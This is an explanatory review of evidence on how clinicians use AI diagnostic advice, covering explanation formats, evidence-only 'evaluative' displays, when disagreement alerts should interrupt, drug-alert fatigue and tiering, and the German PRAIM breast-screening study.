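*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that explanatory text could increase the use of good advice with little sign of increasing the use of bad advice. The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's answer from the start, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis, or a ranked list of five diagnoses.

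Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those who saw only its diagnosis. When the model was right, they gave its answer 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw only the diagnosis. When it was wrong, they gave its answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31%.

Some of the gain came from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Among cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some of those who matched it would have given the same diagnosis without it.

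Written explanations helped the students in Cohen and colleagues' experiments accept good advice and reject bad advice on the logic questions, but may have made them worse at rejecting bad advice on the puzzles. On the logic questions, students who saw a language model's explanation accepted 89% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for students who saw only the answer. Students with explanations were right 72.5% of the time, and this was the only format in which students outperformed the AI. On the puzzles, students with written explanations had the lowest rate of error recovery, 16%, although this could have been chance.

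A smaller experiment with puzzles came closest to testing a display that contradicts the user. Twenty-seven students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and only then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence stayed level. The explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in how easily a reader can use the text. A logic question is made of words, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the question, but a reader has to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes first. This may also be why text and heat maps worked well together in the chest X-ray study, since the map showed readers where to look for what the text described. When the explanation and the diagnosis were equally accurate,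 the combination raised participants' accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation.

So the worry about persuasion is justified for lay people and, on weaker evidence, for doctors reading images outside their specialty, but it does not apply in every case. Explanations seem safer when readers have the knowledge and the material to check each step. However, the experiments used different models, tasks and people, so we cannot tell whether this is why their results differed.

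Clinicians also have to do the check, and many may not. In a study by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians tended to scan a chatbot's answer for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They looked more critically at visual layouts of the reasoning, which let them compare several factors at once.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed removing the AI's verdict. In his "evaluative AI", people choose which hypotheses to consider, and the software supplies evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending any. Miller argues that this would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because people would no longer be deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation.

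Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures the weight of each piece of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*,

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*) ].

If a finding is four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, its weight is log 4, or about 1.4, and it supports the disease. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, even if it is typical of the disease. A negative weight counts against the disease. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the initial odds gives the logarithm of the final odds if the findings are independent of one another once the diagnosis is fixed, but medical findings often aren't. Fever and a raised white-cell count, for example, tend to occur together in infections, so counting both in full would overstate the evidence.

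The researchers tested the design on 302 lay people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong in half the cases. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and the third saw evidence for and against each price category, with no recommendation.

| What participants saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong |
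|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% |
| Its evidence only | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence on every price | 76% | 53% |

When people saw a recommendation, they barely distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap of about 8 points. The gap grew to about 22 points when they saw the evidence on every price, and they took no longer to do the task.

Whether this leads to more right answers depends on how accurate the model is. Removing the recommendation cut agreement with the model's wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with its right answers by about 7. If these rates held for other models, showing the recommendation would lead to more right answers once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because a person who rejects one wrong price can still choose the other wrong one. Many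 medical models are more accurate than that overall, but they are likely to be less accurate in cases where a clinician disagrees. Evaluative displays may therefore be better suited to disagreements than to routine use.

Hiding the verdict also does not stop evidence from misleading people. The price of one house was high, but the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. Every participant who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

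*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested information-only support with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers, who had to decide under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They decided some cases without AI, some with a display that organised the patient's information, and some with that display plus a recommendation.

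Providers made more correct decisions when the AI gave them both information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, although the recommendation was occasionally wrong. With information alone, they did not do significantly better than without AI, or significantly worse than with both. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that organised information is enough in an emergency, but it does not settle whether the recommendation was necessary.

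The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already made a provisional decision, so it worked rather like a clinician-first display. Some providers used it to check their decision, while others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them. Neither kind of support slowed the providers down.

### Making the case for a rival diagnosis

Cabitza's group in Milan has developed "judicial" protocols, in which the software presents alternative or opposing diagnoses and the clinician weighs them as a judge would. These protocols are one kind of "frictional" design, which deliberately slows decisions down, as cognitive forcing functions do.

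When the clinician and the AI disagree, a judicial display presents a case for each diagnosis instead of only for the AI's, which forces the clinician to look for findings that separate the two. The table of agreements and disagreements in the Everett trial partly did this. But a language model can write a convincing case for a wrong diagnosis, so the fact that a diagnosis has an argument behind it is not evidence that it is right. If one case is more fluent than the other, the clinician may choose that diagnosis because of the writing.

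Listing alternatives seems to be a poor substitute for arguing for them. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses gave the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, at least twice the rate for the other formats. The model's top answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. But in cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, the list did about as well as step-by-step reasoning (96% and 94% accuracy).

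Other suggestions keep the contrast but shorten it. Xu and colleagues propose showing a brief rationale for routine cases, with similar cases or conflicting features if the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a related idea, in which the clinician gives a hypothesis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. These proposals follow from the experiment, which did not test them. The judicial protocols are also best treated as a proposal until larger trials with clinicians compare them with a plain verdict. Evaluative AI has good results, but the participants were lay people pricing houses.

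### One disagreement in three wordings

An invented case shows how much a display's wording can change the clinician's task. A woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, chest pain when she breathes in and a temperature of 37.9°C. Her X-ray shows a shadow at the base of one lung. The doctor records pneumonia, a lung infection. The AI's answer is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery. An embolism can cause all of these findings but needs different treatment.

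A display that gives only its diagnosis and a percentage ("Pulmonary embolism, 82%. You entered pneumonia.") doesn't tell the doctor what to look for. It prompts the doctor to compare the number with their own certainty, so a confident doctor will probably keep their diagnosis and a hesitant one may switch.

The display could instead give an explanation: "This is most likely a pulmonary embolism. Sudden breathlessness and pain on breathing in are typical, and the shadow may be lung tissue damaged by a clot." The doctor can confirm every finding within seconds, but this does little to separate the two diagnoses because pneumonia can also cause breathlessness, pain and a shadow. The explanation encourages the doctor to judge whether it sounds right, which it would even if the woman had pneumonia.

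A third version lists the evidence on both sides: "You entered pneumonia. The AI's answer is pulmonary embolism. For pneumonia: raised temperature, shadow on X-ray. Against pneumonia: no cough recorded. For embolism: sudden onset, knee replacement 12 days ago. Not recorded: whether either calf is swollen. A CT scan of the lung arteries could show a clot."

This takes longer to read, and the AI could still have chosen the wrong facts. But it prompts the doctor to go back to the patient, ask about the cough, examine her legs and decide whether she needs the scan. The doctor can order the scan while still thinking pneumonia is more likely. If the woman has been coughing for a week and nobody wrote it down, the doctor can see which line of the display is wrong.

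## When should the system interrupt, and when should it stay silent?

Even a well-worded display takes up a clinician's attention, so designers have to decide which disagreements to show. That decision depends largely on how likely the AI is to be right when it disagrees with the clinician, which can be far below its overall accuracy.

### The chance that the AI is right in a conflict

Suppose that a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, and an AI does so with probability *b*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which means that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the clinician gets wrong than on any others. The AI alone is right with probability *b*(1 − *a*), and the clinician alone is right with probability *a*(1 − *b*). They can disagree in no other way, so the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is

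*q* = *b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)].

If the clinician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, then out of 100 cases the AI alone is right in 18 and the clinician alone in 8. The AI is therefore right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the system interrupted at every disagreement, the AI would be wrong in nearly a third of the interruptions, even though it is wrong in only 10% of all cases.

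The formula is easier to use with odds. Dividing the AI's odds of being right (9 to 1) by the clinician's (4 to 1) gives 2.25 to 1, which is the same 69%. The table shows *q* for other pairs.

| Clinician's accuracy | AI 90% accurate | AI 95% accurate | AI 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 90% | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| 95% | 32% | 50% | 84% |

Better models raise *q* for everyone and make conflicts rarer, because the AI raises fewer false objections. But how much a clinician should trust the same model still depends on the clinician. The 90% model would be right in about two in three conflicts with the weakest clinician in the table, but only one in three with the strongest. If a department sets one threshold for all its staff, most of the objections its best clinicians see will be wrong.

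### Shared errors and longer lists of diagnoses

Clinicians' and AI's errors are seldom independent, because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites mammography evidence that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. Outside medicine, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction, strongly so in forecasting. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

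On a yes-or-no question, the AI and the clinician don't conflict when both are wrong. If the clinician stays 80% accurate and the AI 90%, but shared errors rise from 2 cases in 100 to 5, the AI alone is right in 15 cases and the clinician alone in 5. The AI is then right in 75% of conflicts, up from 69%. When the AI is more accurate, overlapping errors therefore make its displays more believable but leave fewer errors for them to catch. Overlap lowers *q* if the clinician is more accurate. Silence also becomes less reassuring, because 5 shared errors in every 100 cases now go unflagged instead of 2.

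Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of a hospital that checks 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, which is about twice the shared errors expected if their errors were independent. The share of conflicts in which the model is right, *q*, is 57%, compared with 56% if errors were independent, so the overlap hardly affects how far this hospital should trust the model in a conflict. Overlap is also much harder to measure than *q*. With 140 conflicts, the hospital could estimate *q* to within about 8 percentage points, but Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass their proposed test of overlap in only 3% of audits of that size.

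Overlap also affects how people combine the two opinions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who treats all of the AI's evidence as new, even though some of it repeats what the worker already knows. Because the worker counts the shared part twice, a weak AI can make them less accurate than they would be alone. The more the evidence overlaps, the better the AI has to be before it helps.

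When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that in a set of hard cases the clinician is right 50% of the time and the AI 60%, with independent errors. With only two possible diagnoses, *q*, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree, would be 60%. With more than two, if they never make the same wrong diagnosis, then in 100 cases the AI alone is right in 30, the clinician alone in 20 and neither in 20, so *q* falls to 43%. The AI is still more likely to be right than the clinician, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. The display should therefore prompt the clinician to consider other diagnoses as well as compare the two answers.

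### Rare diseases reverse the picture

The formula averages over both kinds of yes-or-no disagreement, those where only the AI flags the case and those where only the clinician does. That average is very misleading when the disease is rare. In an illustrative example meant to resemble breast screening, 0.6% of 100,000 women have cancer. The AI flags 45% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the healthy women (its specificity). The human reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%. The AI's errors are independent of the reader's, both among women with cancer and among women without it.

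| Conflict | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suspicious, reader normal | 41 | 954 | 4% |
| AI normal, reader suspicious | 281 | 3,936 | 93% |

The AI in this example is more accurate than the reader overall (98.7% versus 95.9%) and is right in 76% of all conflicts. But the alert in German breast screening appears only in the first kind of conflict, where this AI is right about one time in 25. The reader has already passed nearly all the healthy women, so almost every false alarm from the AI creates this kind of conflict. Even a 1% false-alarm rate among 99,400 women produces far more of these conflicts than the few cancers that the reader missed and the AI found.

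If the AI's specificity rises to 99.5%, the false alarms halve and the share of these conflicts that are cancer rises to about 8%. If the cancers that readers miss are also harder for the AI, and it finds 30% of them instead of 45%, the share drops to about 3% at the original specificity. The yields measured in real screening programmes also depend on the threshold and on how many readers have already looked.

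In the other kind of conflict, *q* alone is not enough to decide whether the system should interrupt. A display that advised readers to clear the women they suspected of having cancer would be right 93% of the time, but readers who always followed it would miss 281 cancers.

### A rule for speaking

A display is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm plus the attention it takes:

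*q* · *g* · *B* > (1 − *q*) · *h* · *H* + *C*.

Here *g* is the chance that the clinician switches when the AI is right (the corrected share from the first section), and *h* is the chance that they switch when it is wrong (one minus the held share). *B* is the benefit of a helpful switch, *H* is the harm of a harmful one, and *C* is the burden on the clinician's attention, all in the same unit. This is a simplified model for yes-or-no conflicts, and the switching rates in the next example are invented.

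For the alert that is right 4% of the time, suppose that readers switch in 60% of the conflicts where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, and ignore the attention it takes up. The left side is 0.04 × 0.6 × *B* = 0.024*B*, and the right side is 0.96 × 0.3 × *H* = 0.288*H*. The benefit of a correction must therefore be at least 12 times the harm of an induced error. At a specificity of 99.5%, it must be at least about 6 times the harm. For the everyday diagnosis with *q* at 69%, it need only be about a quarter of the harm.

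Twelve induced errors per correction may be acceptable in screening, where a correction means a cancer is found and an induced error means a healthy woman is called back for tests. The reader in the example already calls back about eight healthy women for every cancer found. The same ratio would be too high if an induced error led to major surgery.

When *C* is zero, the rule becomes

*B*/*H* > [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × (*h*/*g*).

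The first factor is 24 for this alert, and the clinician's ability to tell good advice from bad halves it to 12. The result would be 13 using the switching rates from the pooled clinician-first experiments, which were about 33% when the AI was right and 18% when it was wrong. It would be 25 using the rates from the eardrum experiment, because participants there switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Improving what the display shows, or when it shows it, can therefore justify an alert that would otherwise do more harm than good.

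The cost in attention matters most when little is at stake, which is why Gertner's trauma critic would have let unnecessary antibiotics pass.

Researchers have worked on versions of this rule for decades. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, trace the approach to Eric Horvitz, who in 1999 proposed weighing the expected benefit of a computer's help against the drawbacks of offering it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) applies the idea to advice that contradicts a person's first judgment. Its software estimates how likely the person is to accept the advice, partly from their confidence, and withholds it unless the expected gain is large enough. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) shows that the software should always advise if people accept only the advice that improves their decisions and considering it has no drawbacks. The same result follows from the rule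 above when *h* and *C* are both zero.

Selective advice has also worked with real people. In a large experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), participants made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only when its advice was likely to help than when it advised them every time.

### What drug alerts have taught hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts too often. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing systems check it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and show an alert if they find a problem. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI models, but like AI displays that contradict the doctor, they challenge a decision the doctor has already made.

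Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The experts approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts, 44% to 89% for dose alerts, 14% to 57% for alerts about older patients and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Doctors are unlikely to differ that much between hospitals, so much of the variation probably comes from which alerts each hospital had switched on and what its experts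 counted as appropriate.

The quantities in the rule can be roughly estimated from a three-year study at a teaching hospital, summarised by Healthcare Dive. Doctors overrode nearly three-quarters of the alerts, and 40% of those overrides were inappropriate. So doctors rightly rejected about 45% of all alerts and wrongly rejected about 30%. Even if every alert they accepted was correct, at most about 55% of alerts deserved action, and doctors acted on fewer than half of those.

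The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The second reason points to a fault in the software, which could often have found that earlier tolerance in the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* proposes using such evidence to filter out false allergy alerts, and warns that too many false alerts make overriding a habit.

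*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests that a patient's history strongly affects whether doctors accept an alert. The alerts warned that a patient's genes slowed the breakdown of common painkillers. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, and the published counts imply that they accepted 96% of the others.

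It is less certain whether drug alerts help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found better prescribing in 84% of them, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials showed a benefit. Alerts that used the patient's laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, compared with only 5 of 10 for alerts about drug interactions. We would expect this difference under the rule if laboratory results raise *q* by showing that this particular patient is at risk.

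Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked only at interaction alerts and found eight adequate studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

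### Interruptive and passive alerts

An interruptive alert makes clinicians respond before they can continue, while a passive one stays on the screen until they choose to open it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial in US neurology clinics. When a statistical model estimated a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at 2% or more, the clinician got either a pop-up or a short side-panel note that they could open to see the same message.

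Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up but only 4% of the 307 with a passive note, which shows how easily a passive alert can go unnoticed. They documented an assessment in only about half of the pop-up visits where they had decided to do one, so the documented rates were 22% and 4%. Nobody in either group had a recorded suicidal episode in the following month, so the trial could not show whether the extra assessments protected anyone.

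The model predicted an average risk of about 3%, so nearly all of these alerts concerned patients who would not have attempted suicide. They may still have been worth showing, because a false alarm usually led to a few extra questions.

An alert about antibiotics for sinus infections had a similar effect. According to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, the share of patients given the best choice of treatment rose from 7% while the alert ran silently to 30% once doctors could see it. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it. This was a before-and-after comparison, but other care for the same infections hardly changed, so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation.

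Interrupting people does not help if they learn nothing useful. A hospital in Iowa had an alert that appeared when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 in six months to 305 after the hospital made it passive. The interruptions had apparently achieved almost nothing. The median time on hold was 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance, and staff did not report more safety problems.

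Alerts like that can stay in use for years because the people who run them judge them differently from the people who receive them. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital meet regulations or respond to safety events, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve outcomes. The study recommends making an alert more interruptive only as the danger becomes more serious.

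The most extreme interruption is the hard stop, which the doctor cannot override. One randomised trial used an alert that was nearly a hard stop to prevent doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that the trial ended early because some patients got a necessary antibiotic late and others were taken off warfarin by mistake. A hard stop pushes both *g* and *h* towards 1. It catches almost every error the software is right about, but makes no use of the clinician's ability to recognise the software's errors, so it makes sense only when *q* is very high or the danger is extreme.

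### Sorting alerts by severity

Most hospitals need several levels of alert between silence and a hard stop. Tiering, which AI Consult also uses, assigns alerts to levels by severity so that only the most serious ones interrupt the clinician.

The best-known evidence for tiering is a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts in the hospital with tiers and 34% in the one without. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that doctors had little choice, so it may reflect the strength of the top tier more than better attention.

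*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three tiers at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, where the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
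| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The tiers covered different problems and imposed different rules, so the table does not show that the same alert would work 54 times better as a warning. Some of the stopped prescriptions may also have been correct, since the software can be wrong. But the reminders made up 42% of all the flags and changed almost nothing, so they are obvious candidates for silencing.

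Doctors' responses also depended on what the rule checked. They withdrew or changed 68% of prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. Doctors can easily check and fix a dose, but an objection to the reason for treatment challenges their whole plan and may only mean that the recorded diagnosis is incomplete.

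The evidence for removing low-value alerts altogether is better. Bakker and colleagues ran a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, using software set to warn only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Some of the units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the gain came from adding good alerts rather than removing poor ones.

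### Why a threshold for one alert fails for many

Interrupting a doctor with one alert can affect how carefully they read the next, but the rule for when the system should speak doesn't account for this.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, so the reminders may not explain the whole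 decline.

It is less clear that clinicians stop responding to an alert simply because it has been in use for a long time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance, though they cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of the genetic alerts about painkillers in every year from 2020 to 2024, even though the number of alerts more than doubled, to a still low 600 or so a year. These results suggest that too many alerts and too many repeats reduce responses more than time alone does.

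An invented example shows what this does to a threshold. With a strict threshold, a department's AI produces 100 alerts a year, 30 of them right. A looser threshold would add 500 alerts, 20 of them right. Clinicians switch in 60% of the conflicts where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, and the benefit of one correction equals the harm of 20 induced errors. The extra alerts are right 4% of the time. At that rate, the test calculated earlier requires a correction to outweigh only 12 induced errors, so each extra alert passes.

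| Threshold | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Net value, in induced errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 alerts) | 18 | 21 | 339 |
| Loose (600 alerts), same attention | 30 | 165 | 435 |
| Loose (600 alerts), both switching rates halved | 15 | 83 | 218 |

If the extra alerts don't affect attention, the looser threshold is better. If they halve both switching rates, the department gets fewer corrections and about four times as many induced errors, compared with 100 alerts. A drop of only about 22% in the switching rates would erase the whole gain. The cost *C* of an alert should therefore include how much it reduces the value of later alerts, which nobody can see by examining alerts one at a time.

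Steyvers and Mayer simulated a user who becomes 30% less likely to heed the next piece of advice each time they receive advice they did not need. The user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the AI is always right. In one run of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with selective advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In the wider set of simulations with the same settings, the gap between selective and constant advice shrank to 3 percentage points (86.6% against 83.6%).

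Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their model on people. In the model, users tire of advice that is correct but unnecessary. A display that appears only when the AI disagrees with the clinician never repeats what the clinician already got right, so most of the fatigue it causes will come from wrong advice. The model leaves out this kind of fatigue, which is the main problem for such a display.

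Hospitals usually measure that fatigue by the override rate, but a high rate doesn't show that clinicians are fatigued, because they ought to override an alert that is wrong 96% of the time. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For a contradicting display, that would mean a drop in *g* or a rise in *h*.

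A hospital can estimate *q* before anyone sees an alert by running the model silently and checking a sample of the conflicts, including those at thresholds it might use later. Walsh's team and the sinusitis alert team both ran their software silently first. A silent run can't measure *g* or *h*, so the hospital has to measure those after launch and again some months later, when the novelty has worn off and wrong alerts have accumulated.

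## What happened when disagreement alerts were used in breast screening?

PRAIM, the German breast-screening study from the first section, tested disagreement alerts in routine care. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women who attended screening between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists read the mammograms.

Two radiologists read each examination. If either finds it suspicious, both readers and at least one head radiologist hold a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The AI alert comes earlier, when a radiologist reading alone has marked an examination as normal but the model rates it highly suspicious. If the radiologist accepts the alert, the case goes to the conference, which may still decide against a recall.

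### From alert to diagnosis

Radiologists could use either the viewer with AI or their usual software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers chose the AI viewer.

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's score passed the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| The radiologist had marked the images normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
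| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Of the alerts that radiologists saw, 9% (204 of 2,233) led to a cancer diagnosis, about twice the 4% in the invented rare-disease example. The AI may have been right more often than this, because a woman whose radiologist rejected the alert had no further tests unless the other reader suspected cancer.

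The conferences decided against a recall in about half of the cases with an accepted alert. Of the women they did recall in these cases, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

The alert appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, so a radiologist who reads several hundred examinations a week would see only a few alerts in that time. The primary-care clinicians in Ancker's study received far more, with thousands of reminders and drug alerts a year. Alert fatigue therefore seems a smaller risk in breast screening, although Eisemann and colleagues note that the radiologists were still getting used to the AI and might respond differently with experience.

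The alert originated in an earlier simulation by Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their model was less accurate than the average radiologist when it classified every examination. They therefore gave it two thresholds, so that it classified only the examinations it scored as clearly normal or clearly suspicious and left the rest to the radiologist. In the simulation, this raised a single radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0.

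Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every alert. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, so the simulated gains are a poor guide to the alert's effect in practice.

Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the model left unclassified and 16 seconds for those it tagged as normal. If each of the 2,233 alerts added 69 seconds, the difference between alerted and unclassified examinations, they added about 43 hours of reading, or 13 minutes for each cancer diagnosed. The true figure is probably lower, because images that a model flags as suspicious are likely to take longer to read even without an alert.

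### How many of the 204 cancers were extra?

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". This claim is too strong. The alert appears when one radiologist has marked the images normal, but the other may have marked them suspicious, and the case would then have gone to the conference without the alert. For 152,970 of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer, so the other worked without alerts.

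The earlier simulation gives an idea of how often this could happen. In one of its datasets, a single radiologist found on average 87% of the cancers that two readers found between them. If both readers find a share *x* of these cancers and only one finds the rest, then

*x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.87,

which gives *x* = 0.74. So about a quarter of the cancers found in double reading depend on one of the two readers.

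At the detection rate of PRAIM's control group, two readers without AI would have found cancer in about 1,490 of the women in the AI group. In roughly 390 of these women, only one of the two readers would have found it, and in about 270 of those, the reader who missed it would have been using the AI viewer. The model would not have rated all 270 as highly suspicious, but the number is large enough that a good part of the 204 could be cancers that a colleague had already spotted. The alert may still have helped in those cases, because a conference is more likely to recall a woman if both readers are concerned.

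After adjustment, the comparison between the two groups gave one extra cancer per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). For a group of this size, that is about 260 extra cancers, with a plausible range of 80 to 440, so nearly all of the 204 cancers could be extra, or fewer than half. Settling this directly would require counting the cancers for which the other reader had also marked the images normal.

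### The overall result and its limits

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a rate 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted, which matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination and could see the model's "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function for part of the study. As a result, the AI group included a disproportionate number of women who were unlikely to have cancer.

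Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis plan and instead weighted the examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of radiologists and a similar share of examinations that the model had tagged as normal. Before weighting, the detection rates were closer together (6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000), and the AI group had the higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4). The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the weighting.

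The weighting probably worked. When the researchers applied the same method to a placebo comparison, in which AI should have made no difference, the estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%, confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). Still, a randomised trial would not have needed the weighting.

Even a perfectly adjusted comparison could not isolate the alert's effect, because the same viewer also tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. The tag may have let radiologists spend more time on the others. Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that it may have reduced unnecessary recalls by making radiologists less suspicious of tagged examinations. The unadjusted counts don't support this, since the conferences recalled about 12 in every 1,000 women with tagged examinations in the AI group and 11 in the control group.

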